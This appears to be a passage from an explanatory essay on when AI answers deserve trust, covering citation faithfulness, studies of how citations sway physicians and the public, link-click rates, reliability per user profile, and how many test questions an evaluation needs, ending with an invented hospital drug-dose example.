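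The training worked less well when two pieces of information pointed to different answers, as search results often do. It hardly helped when the information was in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives the model and users usually don't see. Zhou and colleagues also warn against reading "none" as proof that the model worked independently. A passage can strengthen an answer the model would have given anyway, and the removal test will not detect this influence. The researchers did not test whether users act on these reports.

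### Does faithfulness matter if the source supports the claim?

A practical reader may object that if the cited page supports the claim, it doesn't matter how the model arrived at that claim.

Once a user has checked a claim against a good enough source, it doesn't matter whether the model read that source. A library's own records, for example, prove its opening date either way. An answer from memory might even be slightly better evidence, because a model that would have given the same answer without the source partly corroborates it. However, the model may have learned the fact from that same source during training.

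The objection fails for claims that the user hasn't checked. People who look up three citations and find them all accurate will naturally assume that the model produced the rest of the answer in the same way. Imagine two systems whose answers look alike. One writes from the pages it cites and gets 98% of claims right, however obscure they are. The other writes from memory and adds citations afterwards, and it gets 99% of well-known facts right but only 60% of obscure ones. A user who checks three well-known facts will find no errors 94% of the time with the first system and 97% with the second, so the system that is much worse on obscure claims is slightly more likely to pass the check.

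The real difference is probably smaller. In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, at least 84% of the classified claims followed the passages, and the exceptions were mostly facts the model could state without them. Qwen2.5-7B kept its memorized number for 13.2% of the claims it could produce without passages, and for 2.9% of the others. So models seem to rely on memory mostly when they have already learned the relevant fact. But larger Qwen models relied on memory more, and nobody can run this test on an answer just by looking at its citations.

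### What a fuller record would contain

A link gives the user an address. A record that dealt with the gaps above would need four more things:

- **The exact passage behind each claim**, saved when the model read it. *Verified Misguidance* describes a model that cited a US climate assessment at a government address that had closed months earlier, which left the user with nothing to check.
- **The date and standing of the source**, including who published it and whether anyone has since corrected, withdrawn or replaced it.
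- **Any contrary evidence that the search found**, along with the number of pages it covered. One supporting trial out of one means something quite different from one out of ten.
- **A mark on every claim that the model calculated, inferred or remembered.** For GPT-5's Covid figure, the record would show the CDC's two estimates and the division.

A search tool could automatically save passages and many publication dates, but marking claims drawn from the model's memory is harder. The best signals that Abbas and colleagues found averaged a discrimination score of 0.79, but when they used such a signal to flag claims, at least 55% of the flags were wrong.

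Ideally, users could trace a claim that a model learned in training back to the training text. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, does part of this for the institute's own models, whose training data is public. It finds passages in that data that match the model's output word for word. A match shows where the wording occurs, but it doesn't prove that the model learned the claim there.

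PaperTrail, a display that Martin-Boyle and colleagues built for scientific papers, comes closer to showing the full record. It splits the papers and the model's answer into claims and matches them. Clicking on a claim in the answer highlights the matching claim from a paper, with the evidence for it. Cards list relevant claims that the answer left out, and a bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covered. PaperTrail compares the answer only with the papers in its collection, so in the experiment, which used four papers, it could not reveal a fifth that contradicted them.

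The display described earlier modestly lowered researchers' trust in the model, from 4.22 out of 7 with ordinary citations to 3.68, but did not lower their reliance on its text. The researchers, who worked at NASA, had roughly 20 minutes per task, and each new question took about 90 seconds to answer. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Another made no edits and only asked questions to check the text. The experiment measured how many words people changed, not whether they removed errors, so some may have used the display to confirm that a sentence could stay.

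## How do citations change what people accept?

A citation can prompt people to check an answer, but it can also make the answer seem well supported before they read the cited page. Researchers have found evidence of both effects. Which effect is stronger seems to depend largely on whether the page appears to agree with the answer.

### Physicians and a source-citing assistant

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied physicians who had to look at the sources before deciding. They built CORA, an assistant that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and searches again, up to twice, if the passages it finds seem insufficient. A language model then chooses an answer based on the ten best passages and lists the ones it used.

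Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin diseases. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, with relevant sentences highlighted. They marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then keep or change their own.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across the 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse.

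Chanda and colleagues measured reliance with two rates, both of which would ideally be 100%:

- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases where the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. It is the share in which the physician switched to CORA's answer, which happened in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%).
- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases where the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. It is the share in which the physician kept the right answer, which happened in 31 of 48 cases (64.6%).

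Wrong advice therefore explains at most 17 of the 23 abandoned answers. In the other six, the physician gave up a correct answer that matched CORA's advice.

Both rates differed sharply depending on whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

| Case | A citation seemed supportive | No citation did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
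| CORA wrong, physician right: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed supportive, physicians adopted correct advice 77% of the time, but they also gave up their own correct answer 65% of the time when the advice was wrong. Chanda and colleagues think the problem is that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that settles the question. They go too far in saying that no source can truly support a wrong answer, because a guideline may be out of date, or may recommend a treatment that suits most patients but not the one in the question.

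Despite the study's title, the physicians rejected CORA's right advice more often (61 times) than they gave in to its wrong advice (17 times). Both mistakes end in a wrong answer, so counting them equally is fairer here than in the first section's example. CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored about five percentage points higher by copying every answer. Even when no citation seemed to support its answer, CORA was right in 50 of the 75 cases where either it or the physician was right, but not both. But the physicians received no feedback, so they couldn't know how accurate CORA was.

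### What apparent support tells a user

Three physicians rated the citations on each of 192 questions. Taking the majority view on each question gives a direct test of apparent support as a signal:

| Majority view | CORA right | CORA wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one citation seemed supportive | 143 | 11 | 92.9% |
| No citation did | 25 | 13 | 65.8% |
| All questions | 168 | 24 | 87.5% |

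Apparent support accompanied 85% of the right answers and 46% of the wrong ones, so it multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 1.9. That would raise the probability that an answer is right from 90% to 94%, just short of the standard for a user who requires 95%. A lack of apparent support is more informative, since it divides the odds by 3.6 and would lower the same 90% to 71%. Apparent support has a discrimination score of about 0.70, slightly below the scores for the models' own confidence in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, though the questions were different.

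Citations were therefore useful for raising doubts about CORA's answers, but much less useful for settling them. A user who accepted only answers whose citations seemed to support them would still have accepted 11 of the 24 errors, and would have rejected 25 right answers.

The effect on physicians' decisions is less certain than the table of reliance rates suggests. Nobody randomly assigned supportive citations, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have read the passages more generously. The two figures for resisting wrong advice also rest on only 23 and 25 decisions, with 95% confidence intervals of 17% to 53% and 79% to 100%. The difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

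Everyone saw citations and got a second look at the question, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the citations, from CORA's answer or from thinking again.

CORA also ran on Llama-4 Scout, an older open model that a hospital could run on its own computers. CORA scored 93.0% on a larger set of similar questions when it ran on GPT-5. Current models are stronger still and would probably make fewer errors, but the study can't show whether a larger or smaller share of those errors would come with convincing citations.

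### An experiment in which sources helped

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found a more encouraging effect in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In their experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. The questions had two possible answers, and fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered them correctly.

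Each participant saw right and wrong answers, with and without an explanation, and with and without three links, in every combination. ChatGPT wrote the answers and explanations, and Perplexity supplied the links. The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

| What came with the answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
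| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources on their own raised agreement with right answers by six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten. In the first row, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers had picked questions whose wrong answers sounded plausible.

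Even when answers cited sources, people still followed about two-thirds of the wrong ones. They agreed with right sourced answers only 1.08 times as often as with wrong ones, so their agreement is almost no help in telling which answers to trust.

The best design also depends on how accurate the assistant is. Theta was wrong half the time, and people did slightly better with sources alone (52.6% right overall) than with sources and an explanation (51.5%). If the same rates held for an assistant that was right 90% of the time, people would be right on 69% of questions with sources alone and 74% with both. Adding the explanation would help once the assistant was right more than about 57% of the time.

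When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but opened none and 19.5% for those who saw no links. Those who opened a link also spent about twice as long on the question. People weren't randomly assigned to open links, and more careful people may have been more likely to do so. Even those who opened a link followed the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the linked pages were mostly accurate.

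Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the explanations for right answers did. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People followed the contradictory explanations 70% of the time, compared with 83% for the other explanations for wrong answers. The contradictions occurred on only three questions, so the questions may account for some of the difference.

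### Why the results differ

Kim and colleagues compared answers with and without links, whereas Chanda and colleagues compared citations that seemed to support the answer with citations that didn't, and had no group without citations. Both results could be right if people tend to accept what the cited page appears to say.

In the Theta experiment, the links came from a different system than the answer and led mostly to accurate pages, so a wrong answer often conflicted with the linked pages. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer for that reason. CORA's model chose its answers from the passages it cited, so its mistakes were more likely to come with a passage that seemed to fit. When no passage seemed to fit, the physicians resisted wrong advice 92% of the time, which is consistent with the benefit that Kim and colleagues found.

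On this account, the effect of citations depends on the share *s* of wrong answers that appear to have support. Using the rates from the CORA study,

share of wrong advice resisted = 0.348*s* + 0.92(1 − *s*).

In that study *s* was 48%, which means physicians would resist 65% of wrong advice. They would resist 86% if *s* were 10%, and 41% if it were 90%. A tool that keeps closely to its sources might make few mistakes, but most of them would come from wrong or unsuitable pages, so *s* would be high. The calculation is only an illustration, because the two rates are imprecise and may not reflect cause and effect.

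The participants also differed. The physicians knew the subject and had to rate every passage, while most members of the public in the other experiment never opened a link. The CORA results are especially worrying in one respect, because the physicians had looked at the evidence and were still misled.

### The effect of citations that nobody has checked

Other experiments have measured how much citations raise trust without requiring anyone to read them. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews on nine subjects, including inflation and vaccine schedules. They randomly added reference links to some answers and made some of the links invalid or invented. Links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and whether the links were valid made no difference. But the gain in trust was clear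 for only three of the nine subjects.

In a smaller experiment, people noticed bad citations to some extent. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, and some participants saw citations taken from other people's questions. Average trust was 7.73 out of 10 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five could easily be due to chance.

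Ding and colleagues' estimates only weakly support their conclusion that citations raised trust even when they were random. A relevant citation raised trust by 0.39 points. The gain from a random one was 0.27 points smaller, or about 0.13, which is small enough to be chance.

The number of citations had a clearer effect when people compared answers side by side. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes from people who asked a question, saw replies from two unnamed AI search tools and chose the better one. Replies with more citations won more often. A reply one standard deviation ahead in citations had an estimated 55% chance of beating an otherwise equal one (coefficient 0.209).

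For about 800 conversations, the researchers also had a language model check whether the citations supported the text. Irrelevant citations were associated with nearly as large an advantage in the votes as supporting ones (0.27 against 0.29). Mistakes by the checking model could have made the difference look smaller than it was. These are also only associations, and replies with more citations may have been better in other ways. But if developers train models on votes like these, the training will do little to favor supporting citations over irrelevant ones.

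Researchers judging answers in their own fields seem less swayed by the number of citations. *SciArena* (2025), a similar platform for scientific questions, found a weaker preference for more citations and a clear one for relevant, correctly placed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of its comparisons, controlling for length and content. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its competitor was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one that drew on more varied sources was 1.8 points more likely to win.

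These results don't mean that experts want fewer sources, because when two answers draw on an equally varied set, the one with more citations may mostly be repeating the same papers. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, experts also penalized answers whose citations didn't match the reference list, by about ten points per standard deviation. Four language models that judged the same answers didn't clearly penalize this mismatch. Developers often use models as substitutes for human judges, so the models they train could fail to learn the experts' caution.

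### How often people open the links

In everyday searches, almost nobody opens a cited source. Pew Research Center analyzed nearly 69,000 Google searches by 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% produced an AI summary, and 88% of those summaries cited at least three sources. The Decoder reports that people clicked a source link in the summary in just 1% of cases. Rates in experiments were much higher:

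| Setting | How often people looked at a source |
|---|---|
| Google searches with an AI summary | 1% clicked a link in the summary |
| Chatbot experiment by Ding and colleagues | 10% of answers with citations, by moving the mouse over one to see its address |
| Online experiment by Kim and colleagues | 26% of answers with links |
| Interviews by Kim and colleagues, with 16 people thinking aloud | 64% |

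Part of the gap comes from the situation, because people who know that a researcher is watching, or that their answer will be marked, have more reason to check. Many Google searches are also trivial, and some people may verify a summary by searching again instead of clicking its links. Individuals also differ widely from the averages. In the online experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they could.

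More recent figures suggest a slight recovery. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews CTR shows early signs of recovery* reports data from Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, in which the click-through rate on searches with AI Overviews rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 2.4% in February 2026. This rate includes clicks on pages the overview doesn't cite, so it isn't directly comparable with the 1%. In a Pew Research Center survey that February, 60% of American adults said they read AI summaries in search results.

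### Reasonable shortcuts and unnoticed errors

For many searches, it is sensible not to open the links. By the first section's rule, a check is worth making only if the effort it takes, *c*, is less than (1 − *p*)*L*. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a summary is 97% likely to be right, an error would do harm equal to 3, and opening and reading a source takes effort equal to 0.2. Even a perfect check would save only 0.03 × 3 = 0.09 on average, so the user should skip it. But if a million people do the same, about 30,000 of them will get a wrong answer, and hardly any of them will find out.

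People open too few links to learn much about how often a tool is wrong. Someone who opens the source for 1% of answers will have checked only ten after reading 1,000. All ten could easily be right even if the tool is fairly unreliable, and that person may then check even less. They may keep the same habit when they ask something more important, such as whether two medicines are safe together.

A cited page is also an imperfect check. For a user with *L* = 9, a perfect check of CORA's answers would be worth 1.13 per answer. Rejecting only the answers whose citations seemed not to support them would be worth 0.48, because it misses 11 of the 24 errors and discards 25 right answers. Reading the sources is therefore worth less than half as much effort as a perfect check.

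Blanchard and colleagues examine when people verify answers from advisors that an organization provides, such as an airline's chatbot or an employer's help tool. They separate *skepticism* (suspecting that an answer may be wrong) from *verification* (checking it) and *reliance* (letting it affect a decision). They also distinguish trying to verify an answer from finding the error. All 18 studies in their main table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined skepticism. When people accept a wrong answer, we therefore often can't tell whether they never doubted it, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and missed the error. These failures need different remedies, and better links would mainly help people who doubt an answer but don't check it.

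The review suggests that people are more likely to verify an answer when something about it looks wrong and checking is easy. Sources make checking easier, whereas an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check. The reviewers found no study that compared riskier and less risky subjects with the same design, so it is unclear whether a riskier subject, such as medicine, makes people check an answer more carefully.

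Organizations can also discourage users from checking answers. A company that advertises its assistant as reliable encourages customers to assume that someone has vetted the answers, even if it also warns them to be careful. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

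Courts have expected more of professionals, and have punished lawyers for filing documents that cited invented cases. Looking up a case is usually quick and skipping it can lead to a penalty, so under the rule almost any lawyer should check. Yet a public database cited in the review listed 1,434 legal cases worldwide involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. The database includes only errors that somebody caught, so it can't be used to measure how often lawyers skip the check.

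## What would an evaluation have to show before trust is warranted?

Users check few answers and often misjudge the ones they do check, so much of the evidence for trusting an answer has to come from tests that others have run. Published tests usually report an average score. Even if the average is high, the test questions may not resemble the user's own, and the score doesn't show which answers are wrong.

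### What an average hides

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, illustrates both problems with a bridge. The pylons are the things an AI system knows, and the planks between them sag more if the pylons are further apart. If spans of 2 and 8 meters alternate, the average span is 5 meters. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under the walker's feet is

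0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters.

Someone who tolerates an average of up to 6 meters would accept the bridge based on the engineer's average but reject it based on the walker's. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. The choice of average also affects which repairs look worthwhile. Adding one pylon per pair of spans, in the middle of either span, lowers the engineer's average to 3.3 meters. The walker's average falls to 3.6 meters if the pylon divides the long span, but only to 6.6 if it divides the short one.

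The full model places all possible questions along a line, with similar questions close together. Each question has a number as its correct answer, and this number wanders at random along the line, so answers to distant questions tend to differ more. The system knows the exact answers at randomly scattered points, with an average of *d* points per unit of length. Between two known points it draws a straight line, which is the best possible guess under these assumptions. For a question at distance *a* from the known point on one side and *b* from the one on the other, the expected squared error is

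*ab* / (*a* + *b*).

This is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two known points. Its average over a gap is one-sixth of the gap's length.

The average gap is 1/*d*. A random question is more likely to fall in a long gap, so the gap around it averages the mean squared length divided by the mean length, or (2/*d*²) / (1/*d*) = 2/*d*. The expected error is therefore

(1/6) × (2/*d*) = 1/(3*d*),

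which is twice the figure for a gap of average length.

Suppose an answer with expected error *e* is worth 1 − *e*/*q* to the user, and ignoring the system is worth 0. The tolerance *q* is the largest error at which an answer is still worth using, so it is high when little is at stake. A user who can't tell which answers are unreliable gets 1 − 1/(3*dq*) on average, and should use the system only if *q* is at least 1/(3*d*). A manager who judged the system by the average gap would adopt it at half that tolerance, 1/(6*d*). Staff with a tolerance between 1/(6*d*) and 1/(3*d*) would then lose by relying on it.

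A user who can see the expected error for each question can accept only the answers worth using. Some questions always lie close to a known point, so this user gains something however little the system knows. Gans's formulas give these average values per question:

| Tolerance, as a multiple of the expected error | Accepting every answer | Accepting only answers within the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
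| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

In the first row, the selective user accepts about 35% of the answers and benefits from a system that would harm anyone who relied on every answer. In the last row, the selective user does almost no better than someone who relies on every answer.

Users could try to learn through experience where a system is reliable, but checking an answer helps them judge only similar questions. Gans derives a bound on how much uncertainty can remain after a given number of checks, even if the user always tests the questions they are least sure about. For a very uneven system, halving this bound takes about four times as many checks if questions vary along one dimension, and about 2,000 times as many if they vary along ten. Although Gans calls it a speed limit, the bound guarantees a minimum rate of learning and doesn't rule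 out faster learning. In Gans's model, learning can also stop altogether. For example, someone who stops asking about tax after a few bad answers won't notice when a new version gets tax right.

The model measures how far a number is from the truth, but many answers are simply right or wrong. It also assumes that the system has no misconceptions and that subjects differ in difficulty only by chance. Its most important assumption is that people ask about every part of the line equally often. In practice they may ask mostly about popular subjects, which the training text also covers best. If the walker spent 80% of the distance on short spans, the average underfoot would be 3.2 meters, better than the engineer's figure. A published average can therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic, depending on what the user asks.

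### Reliability for a particular user

Software engineers have a way of handling this dependence. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) argues that a claim about reliability has to specify who is using the system and what counts as a failure. The *operational profile* lists the kinds of question that these users ask and how often they ask them. If a share *w*ₖ of the questions is of kind *k*, and the system fails on a share *f*ₖ of that kind, then

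failure rate = Σ *w*ₖ *f*ₖ.

Zhao cites results for GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of Ana's questions are like the first set and 10% are like the second, her failure rate is 0.9 × 9.1% + 0.1 × 44.8% = 12.7%. If Ben's proportions are the reverse, his failure rate is 41.2%. They use the same model, and neither would learn their own rate from the average of the two scores.

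How failure is defined can matter even more. Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to about 2% of the hard factual questions described earlier, but got only 48% fully right. Its failure rate is therefore about 2% for someone who only wants to avoid false statements, but 52% for someone who needs a fully right answer every time.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. At a failure rate of *p*, the probability for *N* independent tasks is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of answering 100 questions without an error. The formula holds if every question starts a new session, but within one conversation an early mistake can carry over into later answers.

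The method can also estimate failure rates for kinds of question with few test results. It lets results on Python programming influence the estimate for C++, but not the estimate for law, and it reports a range of estimates to reflect different starting assumptions. This makes good use of scarce data, but it assumes that related tasks have related failure rates, which is less safe to assume for language models than for people.

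### Finding faults and estimating risk

A test can look for faults or estimate how often they will affect users. Zhao compares the first to driving practice, in which an instructor has the learner repeat the maneuvers they find hard, and the second to a driving exam, in which the examiner wants to know how the learner will drive on ordinary roads.

The number of faults in a program is a poor measure of how often it fails. The classic evidence is a 1984 study of nine large IBM software products by the engineer Edward Adams. About a third of the faults were triggered so rarely that each would cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that repairing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

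Many benchmarks for language models concentrate on questions that models tend to get wrong. For example, Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's test of questions that people find easy, kept only those that some earlier model had got wrong. Developers need such tests to find weaknesses, but the error rates don't apply to ordinary use. A test can both find weaknesses and estimate the error rate in ordinary use if it includes a larger share of difficult questions than users ask. The results must then be weighted by how often users ask each kind of question, but weighting can't correct for kinds that the test left out.

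### How many questions does it take?

Suppose that a system answers *n* representative, independent questions without a failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of such a perfect run would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a thousand questions, a tester needs about 3,000 questions without a failure. That figure is 1,000 times the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. One failure raises the number of questions needed to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300.

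This connects the size of a test to the stakes. In the first section, a user who gains 1 from a right answer and loses *L* from a wrong one could accept a failure rate of up to 1/(1 + *L*). The number of perfect answers needed is therefore roughly 3(1 + *L*):

| Loss from a wrong answer | Highest acceptable failure rate | Questions needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 29 |
| 99 | 1% | 299 |
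| 999 | 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers apply separately to each kind of question the user wants to rely on the model for. Showing a failure rate below 1% for each of 20 kinds takes about 6,000 questions in total.

A system also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit in the last row, it has only a 22% chance of answering all 2,995 questions correctly, so failing the test wouldn't prove it unsafe. In an example from Zhao, a customer-service system is acceptable only if serious failures occur in less than 2.5% of conversations. The rate estimated from tests is 1.8%, but rates up to 2.9% remain plausible, so the evidence doesn't yet justify accepting the system.

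Real tests often contain less information than their size suggests. If 3,000 questions are 300 questions in ten wordings each, and the model gets either all ten wordings right or all ten wrong, a perfect score shows only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Yet testing one wording of each question can miss failures. Zhao cites a study in which reformatting a prompt without changing its meaning shifted Llama-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The test should include the wordings that users choose, in realistic proportions. Also, if the markers overlook half of the errors, the true failure rate could be twice the calculated limit.

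### Why an update voids the result

These calculations assume that the system in use is the one the testers examined. A new version may fail on different questions, so 3,000 perfect answers from the old version set no statistical limit on the new one's failure rate. Even if the model stays the same, a change to the developer's hidden instructions, the search index or the safety filters can alter the answers.

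An evaluation has to show more than a better average, because an update can improve the average while making some answers worse. If it halves the errors on common questions and doubles them on rare ones, most users benefit but some face twice the risk. Google's AI Overviews became more accurate when Gemini 3 replaced Gemini 2, but the cited sources fully supported fewer of the correct answers. Gans's model can't represent such a trade-off, because it assumes adding knowledge never makes any answer worse.

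The old results still give some reason to expect good performance, and evaluators can ask the same questions again. Zhao suggests light monitoring between full tests, with a review date and a list of changes that would trigger a new test. New questions or new medical guidelines can make a result obsolete even if the software stays the same. Zhao presents all this as a research program, and nobody has yet validated the full procedure on a deployed system.

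### Predicting success question by question

A test result would be much more useful if it could predict success on a particular question. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) point out in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* that a user can learn almost nothing from DeepSeek-R1's average of 79.8% on a mathematics competition about its chances on any one problem, even if the problem is plainly easy or hard.

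Their method describes questions and models on the same 18 scales, which include logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and how unusual the question is. GPT-4o rated what each of 16,108 questions demanded, from 0 to 5 or more on each scale, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. One small DeepSeek model had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. It solved 90.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, where the typical demand was 2, and 13.3% of a set of olympiad problems, where the demand was often 4 or 5.

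The researchers then trained a statistical predictor for each of 15 models. It received the 18 ratings, plus a rating of how hard the answer was to guess, and estimated the model's chance of success before the model had answered. In the preprint of the study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) compare it with two predictors that worked from the text of the question. These are the discrimination scores, averaged with more weight on the more accurate models:

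| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the question's demands | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Llama model trained on the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Numerical summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Using a model's average accuracy as the predictor scores 0.5, because it gives every question the same chance of success. The ratings did much better and were well calibrated, with an average error of 4 percentage points on new benchmarks. So difficulty can be informative if it describes several of the demands a question makes.

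The results were weaker on new benchmarks, where users may need them most. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, the score fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, the largest drop of any model. Zhou and colleagues attribute such drops to gaps in the training questions and a shortage of questions hard enough for the best models to get wrong. Current models are far stronger than o1, so this shortage has probably worsened.

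Microsoft's research summary, *ADeLe*, states that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right, so always predicting success would be correct 71% of the time, which makes the 88% figure less impressive than it sounds. The figure may also be a discrimination score described as accuracy, since the discrimination score for GPT-4o on familiar tasks was 0.88.

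*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) measures how many answers a user can safely accept, which a discrimination score doesn't show. It sets a limit on the error rate and calculates the share of answers a user can accept without exceeding it. In the first section's example, the share was 80% at a limit of 5%.

Researchers combined 41 models with 12 simple predictors that used only the text of the question. Most did little better than chance, and the best had discrimination scores near 0.7. With good models, users could accept answers to a fair share of the questions if they tolerated errors in 20% of those answers. The share fell sharply at a 10% error limit and was close to zero at limits stricter than 5%. It was also lower on a new kind of test. The most accurate model got only 75% of the main test right, so more accurate current models would let users accept many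 more answers. Better predictors, like the one based on ratings, should help too.

### Doctors, encyclopedias and everyday questions

Most people have never seen their doctor's error rate, and readers don't test an encyclopedia on 3,000 random questions before using it, so it might seem unfair to demand more of a language model.

Trust doesn't require certainty or a personal check. A patient can reasonably trust a doctor who has passed examinations and trained under supervision, and who answers to a licensing body that investigates complaints. These safeguards provide some evidence of quality and give doctors reasons to be careful. An encyclopedia has editors, and many people read the same article, so a reader who spots an error can have it corrected for everyone. A chatbot, however, may write an answer that only one person will ever read.

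We can also learn more about a doctor from an exam than about a model from a test of the same length, because success on hard cases is better evidence that a person can handle simple ones than that a model can. An update can also change a chatbot overnight without changing its name, which can make its old test results less reliable than a doctor's old exam results.

A model doesn't have to be nearly perfect to warrant trust. Doctors make mistakes too, and many people can't see a doctor quickly or at all. If the realistic alternative to a model with a 2% error rate is a person with a 5% error rate, refusing to use the model until its error rate reaches 0.1% would cause more errors than it prevented. The evaluation should compare the model and the person on the same questions. It should also count how often each flags a case as too difficult, since a doctor who refers a patient to a specialist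 may avoid an error that a model would make.

There is a good case that average accuracy is enough when the stakes are low. In Gans's table, knowing how reliable each answer is adds almost no value once the tolerance is three times the expected error. Someone choosing a film, for example, loses little from a wrong answer. If the loss from a wrong answer is no larger than the gain from a right one, any answer with more than a 50% chance of being right is worth accepting. A model that is right 97% of the time on common questions and 60% on obscure ones is then accurate enough for both. If the loss is nine times the gain (*L* = 9), the threshold rises to 90% and the model is no longer accurate enough on obscure questions, so users can't decide which answers to accept from its average accuracy alone.

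Users with little at stake also need very little evidence. Five correct answers to five representative questions are enough to show, at 95% confidence, that a system is right more than half the time. But people often ask the same chatbot about films and medicines, and an evaluation that justifies trust on one topic may provide almost no evidence about the other.

A fixed, narrow use is easier to evaluate than a general chatbot because testers can list the likely questions far more completely. In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) also argue that no finite set of repairs can cover everything people might ask, but that a system with one job tends to fail in a few recurring ways. Their evidence is suggestive at best. In one set of programming tests, two error types covered 86% of the failures, but one of them, AssertionError, mostly records that a program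 gave the wrong output, whatever the cause. They acknowledge that they are assuming the number of failure types is small.

### A worked example: drug doses

Imagine a hospital that wants an assistant to answer nurses' questions about doses. It counts an answer as a failure if the dose is outside the range in the hospital's drug guide, and it accepts a failure rate of up to 1% for each kind of patient. Records of past questions provide the operational profile. The testers include extra questions about the rarer kinds of patient, and pharmacists mark the answers. The results, all invented, are:

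| Patients | Share of nurses' questions | Questions tested | Wrong | Failure rate | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with normal kidney function | 90% | 3,000 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.26% |
| Adults with reduced kidney function | 8% | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Newborns | 2% | 1,000 | 60 | 6.0% | 7.4% |

The overall failure rate, weighted by the profile, is 0.29%, well within the limit. But questions about newborns make up 2% of all questions and 41% of the failures. Because the evaluation reflects how this hospital uses the assistant, which an average score does not, it supports relying on the assistant for most adults. It also shows that the assistant should refer questions about newborns to a pharmacist.

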